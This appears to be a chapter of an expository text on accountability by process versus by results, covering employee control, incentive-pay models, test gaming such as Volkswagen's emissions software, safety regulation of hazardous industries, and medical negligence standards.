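How long to concentrate on method probably depends on what the learner already knows. In seven experiments on physics explanations, VanLehn and his colleagues found that human tutors did better than a step-based program only when students who had not taken physics used material written for students who had. Beginners may need someone to fill in what a step assumes. But *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) reports that some learners neither need nor like this kind of support.

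A new loan officer should therefore probably start by learning how to read accounts and count debts, with a colleague checking each step. She can see which of her loans default, but she should not change her method because of a single default. Once the steps are routine, she can learn more from results if she looks at many loans together. The forecasting tournament fits this pattern loosely, since the forecasters judged on accuracy did better than the others only on later questions. If she works in a new market where nobody yet knows what predicts repayment, there is no reliable method to teach her, so she and the bank will have to start by learning from results.

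## Paying and supervising employees by behaviour or by output

Organisation theorists distinguish two ways to supervise employees. Output control means measuring what employees produce, and behaviour control means telling them how to work and checking that they do so. A bank can use behaviour control in a market it knows well, but may have to use output control in a new one.

Behaviour control resembles process accountability but also includes supervision that never requires employees to explain themselves, as when a foreman stands beside a packer and corrects her as she works. Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied behaviour control and output control across five levels of hierarchy. Managers used behaviour control when they knew which actions led to which results, and output control when they needed evidence of performance that others would accept.

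### Two questions about a job

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, bases the choice between supervising behaviour and supervising output on whether the manager knows how the work turns effort into results and whether she can measure those results.

| Job | Knows how the work produces results? | Can measure the results? | Suitable control |
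|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo moon programme | Yes | Yes | Behaviour or output |
| Tin-can factory | Yes | No | Behaviour |
| Buyer for a fashion boutique | No | Yes | Output |
| Corporate research laboratory | No | No | Selection, shared values and ritual |

Nobody can write rules that make someone a good fashion buyer, but a boutique can easily count a buyer's sales and see how far it had to mark down her leftover dresses. Measuring results is little use to a manager who can't risk a bad one. The Apollo engineers could specify every step of a moon flight, and anyone could tell whether the capsule came back, but they still relied on behaviour control, with hundreds of ground controllers, because they could not risk learning from a failure.

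The tin-can factory is an odd example, since cans are easy to count and test. Ouchi seems to mean that nobody needs to inspect the cans if the workers and machines have followed the right steps. Bank lending falls between the four cases, because a bank knows part of what predicts repayment and can measure the rest only years later.

Ouchi also argues that judging by price is cheaper than supervising by rules. In one company's parts division, 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year by comparing manufacturers' quotes, while the warehouse needed about 1,400 people. But a warehouse needs people to lift and pack things however it supervises them, and managers made up a larger share of the buying staff (3 of 22, or 14 per cent) than of the warehouse staff (about 150 of 1,400, or 11 per cent). The example shows that a few buyers can deal with thousands of suppliers by comparing prices,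 but not that employees need fewer managers when judged by results.

### When neither method nor result can be judged

A research laboratory can't prescribe the steps to a discovery, and it may take decades to learn what a discovery was worth. Ouchi thinks such organisations have to rely on what he calls clan control. They hire people whose long training has taught them the right values, then reinforce those values through customs such as professional meetings, publication in journals and tough questioning in seminars. These customs reward the attitudes that the laboratory hopes will lead to discoveries, though they may look useless to a new manager.

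Ouchi describes credit societies among Chinese and Japanese Americans whose members knew so much about each other that they could make loans too risky for any bank. Birth determined who could join, and the societies did not state an interest rate.

Clan control works poorly where staff turnover is high or staff differ widely in background. Ouchi also admits that a clan can go far wrong before anyone corrects it. Its members may agree on methods that don't work, and they have no rulebook or measured results to check those methods against.

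### Why some shops pay commission

In *Control*, Eisenhardt (1985) tested part of this scheme on shop assistants' pay. She approached all 95 small specialty shops in a shopping centre near San Francisco and got usable answers from 54. In 33 of them, assistants earned a salary or an hourly wage, which she counted as behaviour control. In the other 21, commission made up at least 30 per cent of their pay.

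The best predictor of whether a shop paid commission was how much help its assistants gave customers, with more help making commission more likely. Eisenhardt's explanation is that managers can't prescribe good service because it varies with the customer and the product. Alternatively, commission may have more effect on what an assistant does when she spends half an hour advising a customer, because she then has more influence on the sale. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

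Shops were more likely to pay salaries if managers could easily see their staff. Small chains, for which commission is expensive to administer, also favoured salaries. They seemed to make up for the lack of commission by supervising more closely, which conflicts with Ouchi and Maguire's conclusion that behaviour and output control do not substitute for each other. Salaries were also somewhat more common in trades with many competitors and business failures, though the evidence for this was weaker.

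Eisenhardt combined these factors into a rule that correctly classified the pay system in 45 of the 54 shops, or 83 per cent. Guessing "salary" every time would have been right in 61 per cent. The rule would probably do worse in a new shopping centre, because Eisenhardt tested it on the same shops she had fitted it to.

Commission made shop assistants accountable for sales, even though they usually didn't choose the stock, prices or advertising. Eisenhardt suggests that shops accept this mismatch because commission motivates people. But her survey covers only what shops did, so it can't show whether they would have earned more by doing something else.

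### How much of the result an employee should receive

Economists treat the choice as a problem between a principal, here the bank, and an agent, here the loan officer. The standard model is a simplified version of the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses*. It gives an exact answer to how much of her output she should receive:

1. The officer chooses her effort, *e*. Output equals *e* plus noise, which averages zero and has variance σ². The bank sees the output but not the effort.
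2. Her pay is a fixed salary plus a share, *s*, of output.
3. Effort costs her *ce*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. She works until the next unit would cost her as much as it earns, which happens when *ce* = *s*. Her effort is therefore *s*/*c*.
4. The noise makes her pay uncertain, with variance *s*²σ². She dislikes risk to a degree *r*, so bearing it costs her *rs*²σ²/2. The bank has to add that amount to her salary, or she will work elsewhere.
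5. The joint gain to the bank and the officer is the expected output minus the costs of effort and risk: *s*/*c* − *s*²/(2*c*) − *rs*²σ²/2.
6. A slightly larger share stops raising this gain when 1/*c* − *s*/*c* − *rs*σ² = 0. Solving for *s* gives the best share, 1/(1 + *rc*σ²).

The salary doesn't appear in the joint gain because it only divides the gain between them.

If *r* and *c* are both 1 and the noise is 4, the best share is 1/5, or 0.20. The officer's effort is also 0.20, and the joint gain is 0.10. Without noise, she should receive the whole output, and the gain would be 0.50. If the bank gave her the whole output despite the noise, she would work as hard as in the noiseless case, but the risk would cost 2, turning the gain into a loss of 1.5. This loss illustrates the earlier complaint that making people answer for luck wastes money.

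The model assumes that pay rises in a straight line with output. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in 1987 that this is the best form of pay if the employee keeps adjusting her effort over the period and can see her output so far. A bonus that depends on reaching a target by December doesn't fit the model.

### Adding a measure of the process

Suppose the manager also scores the officer's files, and the score equals her effort plus separate noise with a variance of only 1. The bank can now pay her a share of both measures. Her effort depends on the sum of the two shares, so the bank should split that sum in the way that exposes her to the least risk. It does this by weighting each measure in inverse proportion to the variance of its noise, which gives the file score four times the weight of output.

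With that division, the combined measure has a noise of 0.8, so the total incentive should be 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.56, with 0.44 on process and 0.11 on output. Effort rises from 0.20 to 0.56 and the joint gain from 0.10 to 0.28.

Pay should still depend partly on output, although output is much noisier than the file score. Paying for the file score alone would produce a gain of 0.25. Adding output raises the gain a little because the two measures have different errors, which partly cancel out.

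Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in 1979, which economists call the informativeness principle. Pay should depend on a measure if it adds information about what the employee did, beyond what the bank's existing measures show. Otherwise, tying pay to it only makes the employee's pay riskier. So if the file score showed the officer's effort perfectly, her pay should not depend on output, just as a loan's result should not change a manager's opinion of her decision when the file already shows everything about it.

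A measure that the officer cannot influence can help the bank interpret her output, even though it doesn't show her effort by itself. Suppose 3 of the 4 units of noise in her output come from the local economy, and the bank can see how loans perform across the region. If the bank pays her on output alone, subtracting the regional effect reduces the noise to 1 and raises the best share from 0.20 to 0.50.

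### When employees game the process measure

Now suppose the officer can raise her file score by polishing the paperwork as well as by working. Polishing takes effort but doesn't benefit the bank. She will keep polishing until the extra pay no longer justifies the effort, and the bank will in effect pay for that wasted effort.

In this model, gaming affects the best pay scheme just as extra noise would. If polishing is as hard for her as real work, the bank should set pay as though the noise in the file score were 2 instead of 1. If polishing is a quarter as hard, the bank should set pay as though the noise were 5. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out the same equivalence between manipulation and measurement error.

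| Measures in use | Share on output | Share on process | Effort | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 0.20 | None | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Output and a process score nobody can game | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Same, but gaming costs as much as work | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Same, but gaming costs a quarter as much | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

When gaming is easy, output gets more weight than process, and the officer puts more effort into polishing files (0.55) than into working (0.31). Even then, the bank does better with the process score than without it. This result may be too optimistic, because it assumes that polishing files takes no time or energy away from borrowers.

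### Jobs with several tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom study what happens when time spent on one task leaves an employee less time for others. In their leading example, a school considers paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests don't measure.

Under their formula, if the tests are accurate or the teacher doesn't mind risk, the school should reward each extra hour of test preparation by its value minus the value of the other teaching it displaces. Suppose an hour of preparation is worth $10 to pupils and displaces half an hour of other teaching. If the other teaching is worth $16 an hour, the right reward is $2. If it is worth $24 an hour, the school should discourage extra test preparation, even though the preparation does pupils some good.

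Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. Homeowners rarely put a bonus for finishing on time into a building contract, though delays are common and can be miserable. Suppose a builder willingly works 10 hours without a bonus and divides them as the owner asks. If the value of the job is the hours spent on careful work multiplied by the hours spent on speed, five of each gives 25. Any bonus for speed gives him a reason to move all his time to speed, and the value falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed price is best in such a case even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The result depends on two strong assumptions, that careless work is worthless and that the builder has no conscience or reputation to protect. Under weaker assumptions, a small bonus might do no harm.

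Steven Kerr had described the same mistake without mathematics in a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples is the university that hopes its professors will teach well but rewards them mainly for research. Kerr partly blamed managers' fondness for simple, countable standards. His article consists mostly of examples, so it can't show how often the mistake happens or how much harm it does. Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain when a weak incentive, or none, is better than a strong one on the wrong task.

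Their theory also suggests remedies other than weaker bonuses. An employer can give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the measurable tasks don't lead anyone to neglect the others. It can also restrict what employees do with their time. An employer can safely let a salesperson on commission run personal errands during the day because she loses sales by doing so, whereas an official on a fixed salary needs stricter rules.

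A firm can also combine the two kinds of control. *Monitoring and Incentives in Sales Organizations* models a firm that monitors one part of a salesperson's work and pays by results for the other. In the model, firms that rely heavily on incentive pay benefit more from hiring people who tolerate risk, but those people also earn higher wages.

### Sales forces and franchises

Studies of sales forces fit the several-task theory fairly well. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on electronics firms, which often employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent agents in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers found it to measure each person's sales. In-house sales forces were also more common where work other than selling, such as promoting new products, mattered more.

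Fast-food chains show a similar contrast between franchisees, who own their restaurants, and managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, while managers typically received no explicit incentive. A salaried manager with a large sales bonus could neglect the restaurant's future and then leave, whereas an owner who did so would lose money when she sold it.

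In 1987, Anderson and Richard Oliver argued that the form of control also shapes the salespeople. They expected people under behaviour control to be more committed to the firm and more cooperative, and people under output control to care more about pay. Comparing existing sales forces is a weak test of this, because firms choose commission for particular kinds of selling and people who care about money may look for jobs that pay commission. The electronics studies help explain which firms choose each system, but they don't show how the system affects staff.

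### Piece rates for windscreen fitters

The best-known evidence that output pay works comes from Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995 it switched from hourly wages to piece rates, which pay a set amount for each job. *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, by Hall, Lazear and Madigan, quotes the company's chief executive, who had noticed that fitters replaced only about two and a half windscreens in an eight-hour day, although each took an hour.

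Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44 per cent when a firm switched from hourly pay to performance pay. Profits also rose, which suggests that hourly pay had been a mistake. An earlier version of the paper estimated the gain at 20 to 36 per cent, depending on what Lazear held constant, and reported that workers received about half of the worker-specific gain in higher wages.

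Some of the increase came from the same people working harder, and some came from piece rates attracting more able fitters, as Lazear had predicted. Safelite benefits from both, but if every firm switched to piece rates, they could not all hire the best fitters.

Fitting windscreens also suits output pay unusually well, because the firm can count the jobs, one person does each of them, and a customer will probably notice a leak. If a bank paid officers for each loan they approved, they would probably approve many more loans too, but defaults would probably rise sharply some years later.

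### Executives paid for luck

The informativeness principle implies that a company should not pay its chief executive for luck it can observe. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, tested this with American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. No single executive controlled the world oil price, so boards should have ignored profits that came from changes in that price when setting pay.

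Boards raised pay when the oil price lifted company returns. Pay rose by about 0.8 per cent for each one-percentage-point rise in a company's accounting return. When the rise in returns came from the oil price, pay rose by about 2.15 per cent, though that estimate is too imprecise to show that pay responded more to luck than to performance in general. When performance was measured by shareholders' wealth, the two effects were almost equal. The researchers found similar results among 792 large companies when they measured luck by exchange rates or by the performance of the whole industry.

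They suspect that many executives in effect set their own pay and can take more when profits are high and shareholders are content. In support of this, they found that each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33 per cent. They also consider innocent explanations. An oil executive's skills may be worth more to other employers when oil is expensive, or a board may want him to anticipate price changes. Outcome bias could also contribute if directors mistake a rising oil price for good management, and large shareholders may reduce pay for luck simply because they watch more closely.

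Later researchers claimed that boards reward good luck more than they punish bad luck. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, tried more than 200 versions of the analysis and found no such pattern. They could reproduce the earlier result, but it disappeared when they made small changes to the method and when they used data from 2002 to 2014. Their finding removes one piece of evidence that executives exploit shareholders, but it does not show that boards filter luck out of pay.

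### Why output pay is common where uncertainty is high

The formula for the best share predicts less output pay where results are noisier. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) reviewed the evidence and found little support for this prediction. Of 11 studies of executive and similar pay, three found the predicted pattern, three found the opposite and five found no clear relationship. Farmers who paid rent with part of their crop kept a larger share when their harvests were riskier. Companies were also more likely to franchise their outlets in riskier settings.

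Prendergast's explanation is that uncertainty also affects who should make decisions. He imagines a construction company with projects in Canada, which it knows well, and Armenia, which it doesn't. In Canada, head office can tell the project manager what to do and check that he does it. In Armenia, head office doesn't know what the manager should do, so it lets him decide and ties his pay to the project's profit.

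Suppose a project earns 100 with the right plan and nothing with the wrong one. A manager paid by results always finds the right plan, but paying him that way costs 10, so delegating to him earns 90. Suppose also that head office picks the right plan 95 per cent of the time in Canada but only 60 per cent of the time in Armenia. Giving orders then earns an average of 95 in Canada, which is more than delegating earns, but only 60 in Armenia, where delegating is better. Delegating remains better in Armenia even if the greater risk there raises the cost of output pay to 30, because it still earns 70.

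The argument depends on a trustworthy measure of results. If Armenian accounts are so easy to falsify that output pay costs 45, delegating earns only 55, and head office should return to giving orders. Prendergast accepts this, and expects to see his pattern mainly in work such as farming and franchising, where results are easy to measure.

Eisenhardt's study of shops helps reconcile the two theories because she measured two kinds of uncertainty separately. Commission was more common where managers could not prescribe the work, as Prendergast would expect, and somewhat less common in risky trades, as the formula predicts. A study that measures only how much results vary may mix these effects. A bank therefore has reason to tie loan officers' pay less closely to results when the local economy is volatile, but more closely when it does not know how to lend there.

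## Regulating hazardous industries by procedure or by performance

A government that regulates oil platforms or meat plants must choose, much as an employer does, between controlling methods and controlling results. But an accident often harms people outside the firm, so the firm has less reason to prevent it than the government would like. The worst accidents are also so rare that a regulator may see no bad results until one has already happened.

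### Three ways to regulate a meat plant

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three kinds of regulation. Prescriptive regulation, which they call technology-based, specifies what a firm must do, such as which equipment to install. Performance-based regulation specifies the result and leaves the method to the firm. Management-based regulation requires a firm to identify its own hazards, plan how to control them and, usually, document that it follows the plan.

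| Type | Rule for a meat plant | What an inspector checks | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Chill every carcass to 4°C within four hours | Temperatures and times | One rule may not suit every plant |
| Performance-based | Keep the share of samples containing *Salmonella* below a limit | Laboratory results | Samples are few, and some meat has to leave before the results arrive |
| Management-based | Find each point where contamination could occur, set a limit there, monitor it and record any failure | The plan and the records | The plant can leave out hazards that are expensive to fix |

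The chilling rule is a made-up example, but the US Department of Agriculture adopted rules of the other two kinds in 1996. Until then, its inspectors had relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which doesn't reveal bacteria. The management-based part is called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP).

Coglianese and Lazer recommend performance-based rules where a regulator can measure results cheaply, and prescriptive rules where firms are alike and their technology changes little. Management-based rules make most sense where neither condition holds. This is close to Ouchi's scheme for supervising employees, except that Ouchi wanted organisations to rely on shared values when they could judge neither method nor result. A government can't do that with meat plants because it doesn't choose who runs them, so it requires the plants to plan instead.

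Regulators often use these labels loosely. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Transportation Research Board, 2018), a report by a National Academies committee, found that American pipeline and offshore regulators described their management-based rules as "performance-based", probably because both kinds of rule leave firms some freedom. A pipeline company can comply fully with the management-based rules and still have a leak, so they are a form of process accountability, though many of the committee's members had assumed that they required firms to achieve certain safety results.

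A performance-based rule may also leave firms less freedom than it seems to. When American regulators cut one emissions limit for engines by nearly 90 per cent in 2007, most manufacturers had to fit catalytic converters because no other technology available at the time could meet the new limit.

### Volkswagen and the emissions test

"Performance" can mean a measured result, a predicted one or a test score. A regulator might measure the sulphur leaving a power station's chimney, accept a calculation that everyone could leave a building within a set time, or test a car in a laboratory.

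American rules limited how much nitrogen oxide a car could emit per mile, but regulators mostly checked this by running cars on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road.

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by measuring cars' emissions as they drove on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

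This is a clear case of gaming, but a prescriptive rule might not have prevented it. The cars already had equipment for cleaning their exhaust, so an inspector who checked only for that equipment would have passed them. Testing cars under less predictable conditions was a better remedy, and the European Union began requiring road tests for new models in 2017.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

Under New Zealand's Building Act 1991, the building code required walls to keep out water that could cause damage, but left the method largely to builders. They could follow an officially accepted design or persuade the local council or a private certifier that another design would work. Nobody can measure when a house is finished whether its walls will stay dry for 15 years, so councils and certifiers had to rely on predictions when they approved unfamiliar designs.

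Many of the predictions were wrong. In the 1990s, builders put up many houses with smooth, plaster-like cladding, often without eaves or a gap behind the cladding to let water drain. Water got in and was trapped. A change in timber standards also let builders use untreated pine frames, which rot quickly when wet.

Owners often discovered the rot years later, when the company that built the house might no longer exist. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimated total liability of $11.3 billion and reports that earlier reviews blamed the performance-based law. A later version of the analysis, Regulatory Toolkit's *Weathertight Buildings and Performance Based Regulation*, points to weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the law. It also argues that insurance and lawsuits failed to identify and price the main causes of the leaks.

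The performance-based code probably deserves only part of the blame. The timber standard was a specification, and the authorities can get specifications wrong too. Many apartment blocks in British Columbia rotted similarly in the 1980s and 1990s under a more prescriptive code. New Zealand's particular mistake was to let builders try new methods without finding out quickly whether they worked. In 2004 it replaced the system with a more conservative one that is still performance-based, according to the thesis *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*.

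In *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (2007), the political scientist Peter May compared the leaky buildings, which he had studied in a 2003 article, with other cases. He found gaps in accountability in the regulation of building and fire safety, food and nuclear power. He warned that such gaps can make regulation less effective and give industry subtle ways to capture its regulators.

### Why a clean record reveals little

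For rare disasters, a regulator cannot avoid relying on predictions by waiting to see which firms have accidents. A plant with a yearly accident risk of 1 in 1,000 has a 99.0 per cent chance of going ten years without an accident, compared with 99.9 per cent for a plant with a risk of 1 in 10,000. If a regulator initially thinks a plant is equally likely to be either kind, ten years without an accident should raise its confidence that the plant is the safer kind from 50 to only 50.2 per cent.

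Pooling many plants helps, as it does with loans. Over ten years, 300 independent plants would have a 5 per cent chance of a clean record if each had the higher risk, and a 74 per cent chance if each had the lower one. A clean record would therefore be good evidence that the industry as a whole is fairly safe, but it would not identify the few dangerous plants.

An accident is much stronger evidence, since it is ten times as likely at the more dangerous plant. But if 5 plants in 100 are dangerous, a plant that has an accident has only about a 34 per cent chance of being one of them. The Transportation Research Board's committee warns that a regulator may conclude from a long quiet period that its rules work when they don't, and that one catastrophe can discredit rules that were working.

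The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers. Weeks earlier, President Obama had said that new technology had made offshore drilling significantly safer. On the day of the explosion, visiting managers had congratulated the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. That record mostly reflected how well the crew avoided falls and crushed fingers, which have different causes from blowouts.

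Regulators can also count leaks, small fires and other near misses, which are common enough to show trends. The committee supports this but doubts that near misses track the risk of a disaster closely enough for regulators to set binding limits on them. Such limits would also give firms a reason to stop reporting near misses.

### When a firm cannot pay for the harm

A government could in principle skip detailed rules and make firms pay for any harm they cause. This simplest form of outcome accountability would work even for rare accidents if firms expected to pay in full, but a firm bankrupted by a catastrophe can't do so.

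Suppose a company worth $100 million runs a plant with a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. New equipment costing $1 million a year would cut the risk to 1 in 10,000, preventing an average of $9 million of damage a year. But the company can't lose more than its $100 million, so the equipment would save it only $90,000 a year on average, and it will not buy the equipment unless someone makes it.

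The economist Steven Shavell set out the general argument in 1984. Liability has two advantages over regulation: firms usually know more than regulators about their own risks, and courts need to act only when harm occurs. Regulation is better where firms could not pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit, for example because food poisoning is hard to trace to a particular plant. Shavell concluded that governments should often use both, because neither solves every problem.

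### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On July 6, 1988, a maintenance crew on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. That evening another pump failed. The night crew, who did not know the valve was missing, started the first pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fires that followed destroyed the platform. The disaster killed 167 people.

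The platform had a permit-to-work system meant to prevent this mistake. Each shift was supposed to learn from written forms which equipment was out of use. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that workers often did not follow the system. A government inspector had visited the month before the accident without noticing how badly it worked.

Cullen recommended in 1990 that Britain replace its detailed offshore rules with a system modelled on Norway's. Since then, the operator of each installation has had to write a safety case, a documented argument that it has found everything that could cause a major accident and has controlled the risks. The operator must reduce each risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. AI developers have since borrowed the idea of the safety case.

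A typical safety case is several hundred pages long. The operator must consult workers' safety representatives, get the regulator to accept the document, and review it at least every five years. An operator doesn't break the rules just by having an accident, but it does if it fails to do what it committed to in the safety case.

British offshore inspectors spend two or three days on an installation and try to work with the operator to solve problems. In 2015, their inspections and investigations found more than 750 failings but led to only 35 enforcement notices. American offshore inspectors, who make short visits and mostly work from checklists, issued about 2,400 notices in 2016. These figures reflect different styles of enforcement and don't show which country's platforms are safer.

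The British approach needs regulators with enough expertise to challenge an operator's engineers. It also depends heavily on trust, because safety cases are not public and outsiders can't check what the regulator and operator have agreed. Its flexibility is limited, because Britain has kept some detailed rules and operators often argue that a risk is under control by promising to follow an industry standard.

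A safety case can easily become cosmetic compliance. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed recently but, like the permit forms on Piper Alpha, had not served its purpose. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had treated the document largely as paperwork.

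### Making firms look for hazards

Management-based rules are supposed to use what firms know about their own plants, but firms may prefer not to know some things. Coglianese and Lazer show why with a model. Suppose a study of a factory's chemicals has a 10 per cent chance of finding a change that would save the firm $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so if it costs $150,000, the firm won't do it voluntarily. The government then needs only to require the study, because the firm would gladly make the change if it knew about it.

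A Massachusetts law requires firms to plan how to use less of toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

Now suppose the study also has a 10 per cent chance of finding a change that would benefit the public but cost the firm $2 million, and that the government would force the firm to make it. The study is now worth minus $100,000 to the firm, before the cost of the study itself, so the firm will avoid looking or hide what it finds. Coglianese and Lazer think regulators usually have to enforce both the planning and the action, which is difficult because hazards that only the firm understands are the easiest to leave out of the plan.

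Early inspections of food companies support this worry. The US Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year and usually examined one product line, which was not running during about half of the visits. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors still had plans that violated them. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but few of them could judge a plan's design. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44, mostly because the hazard analysis was incomplete.

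### Whether management-based rules reduce harm

Harm may still have fallen, since even a flawed plan can be better than none. After HACCP began, the share of American meat and poultry samples containing *Salmonella* fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product. Illness from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. But these are before-and-after comparisons, which can't separate the effect of the planning from that of other changes, including the *Salmonella* limits the government introduced along with HACCP.

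The evidence on chemical accidents is weaker. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997, but the first of the two main federal rules came only in 1992. In Massachusetts, toxic emissions fell by 87 per cent between 1990 and 1999, more than the national average, but several other New England states also did better than average without a comparable law.

Norway's regulator estimated that the risk of a major offshore accident fell by about half in a decade. It based this on a weighted count of gas leaks, fires and other warning signs, which is sensible when disasters are rare. But the estimate depends on how well those signs predict disasters, and Norway had no comparison group working under different rules.

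The best study is probably a 2007 paper by the economist Lori Bennear. She followed about 31,000 American manufacturing plants and compared those in 14 states that required pollution planning with those elsewhere. Toxic releases fell more in the plants that had to plan. Unlike the before-and-after comparisons, this design accounts for national trends. But states that pass such laws may differ in other ways, and plants report their own releases. The study also covered only routine pollution, so it can't show whether planning prevents explosions.

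There is little other good evidence. Coglianese and Nash (2006) noted in *Management-Based Strategies* that few empirical studies existed, and 12 years later the Transportation Research Board's committee still found systematic research lacking. Management-based rules have probably reduced some everyday harms, but the case for using them against rare disasters rests mainly on the argument that no regulator could foresee every hazard in thousands of different plants.

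### A new American rule for reactors

American nuclear regulation is moving away from prescriptive rules. On March 25, 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) affirmed Part 53, a new set of rules for licensing commercial reactors, which took effect on April 29. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the existing rules largely suit big reactors cooled by ordinary water and fit many newer designs badly. Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write an alternative. Applicants can still use the older routes, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

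The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) describes the rule as "risk-informed, performance-based, and technology-inclusive", meaning that it takes account of how likely accidents are, concentrates on results, and covers many types of reactor. For designs with little or no operating history, applicants will have to predict much of how those designs will perform. The rule also has management-based parts. Campbell points out in *Navigating Nuclear* that operators must run a programme to control radioactive discharges and monitor the environment.

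More changes are likely. A presidential order requires what K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, and the NRC issued Part 53 during that revision. The NRC has also proposed letting applicants rely in some circumstances on earlier government authorisations and tests of a design, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

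The NRC will not be able to tell from accident records for a long time whether Part 53 works. Ten reactors running under it for ten years would have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a severe accident if each had a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and still a 90 per cent chance if each had a risk of 1 in 1,000. In the meantime, the NRC will have to judge the reactors mainly by their designs, their equipment failures and how their operators run them.

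## Judging professionals by standards of practice or by results

A nuclear regulator employs engineers who can examine a reactor's design, but a patient usually can't judge his surgeon's work, even afterwards, because he might have recovered with a worse surgeon or died with the best one. People who hire lawyers, auditors and company directors have much the same problem.

Results also depend heavily on the case. Even an excellent cancer specialist sees more patients die than a dermatologist does. Courts therefore usually judge professionals against a standard of care, the level of skill and care they owe their clients. Many American injury lawyers are nevertheless paid by results, taking a share of what they win and nothing if they lose, but they can turn down weak cases, which an emergency physician can't do.

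### Negligence in medicine

A patient who sues a physician for negligence has to prove that the physician fell below the standard of care and that this harmed him, so a bad result alone is not enough. The physician in Baron and Hershey's bypass case would not be liable for the man's death if a competent physician could have chosen to operate.

Courts infer negligence from some results that rarely happen without it, such as a sponge left inside a patient. Suppose careless surgical teams leave a sponge behind in 1 operation in 1,000, and careful teams in 1 in 100,000. Finding a sponge then multiplies the odds that the team was careless by 100. If 10 per cent of patients die after a careless operation and 8 per cent after a careful one, a death multiplies those odds by only 1.25.

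The result also matters because a careless physician whose patient recovers has no harm to pay for. In principle, courts use process to decide fault and the result to set damages, but hindsight bias makes it hard for jurors to judge the physician's conduct without being influenced by the result.

### Custom or competence

For most of the twentieth century, American legal scholars agreed that physicians set their own standard by what they customarily did. Other trades did not have this privilege. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new devices.

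Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, gives the two main arguments for treating physicians differently. The first is that jurors don't know enough medicine to call a widespread practice negligent. The second is that physicians will put their patients' interests ahead of their own income when they set standards. In 2017, Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a decision that customary care need not be scientifically tested or proven effective.

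Peters thinks both arguments are weak. Many customary practices have little evidence behind them, and cardiologists who perform invasive procedures recommend them far more often than those who don't. Custom can also protect outdated care. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict blood sugar control reduced the complications of diabetes, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of tests each year. A physician who neglected the tests was therefore doing what most of her colleagues did.

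Custom is also difficult to establish. Expert witnesses rarely know what fraction of physicians would have done as the defendant did, so in practice many courts let them say whether the care was acceptable. By 2000, about 40 per cent of states had moved from custom to the standard of what a reasonable physician would do.

In 2024, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law influence courts, adopted a new standard for medical negligence. epocrates' *Malpractice a new legal standard for medical negligence* quotes its definition of reasonable care as what is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers in the same or similar circumstances". A physician who is less skilled than most of her colleagues can still meet this standard, and she should be able to, because half of all physicians are below the median.

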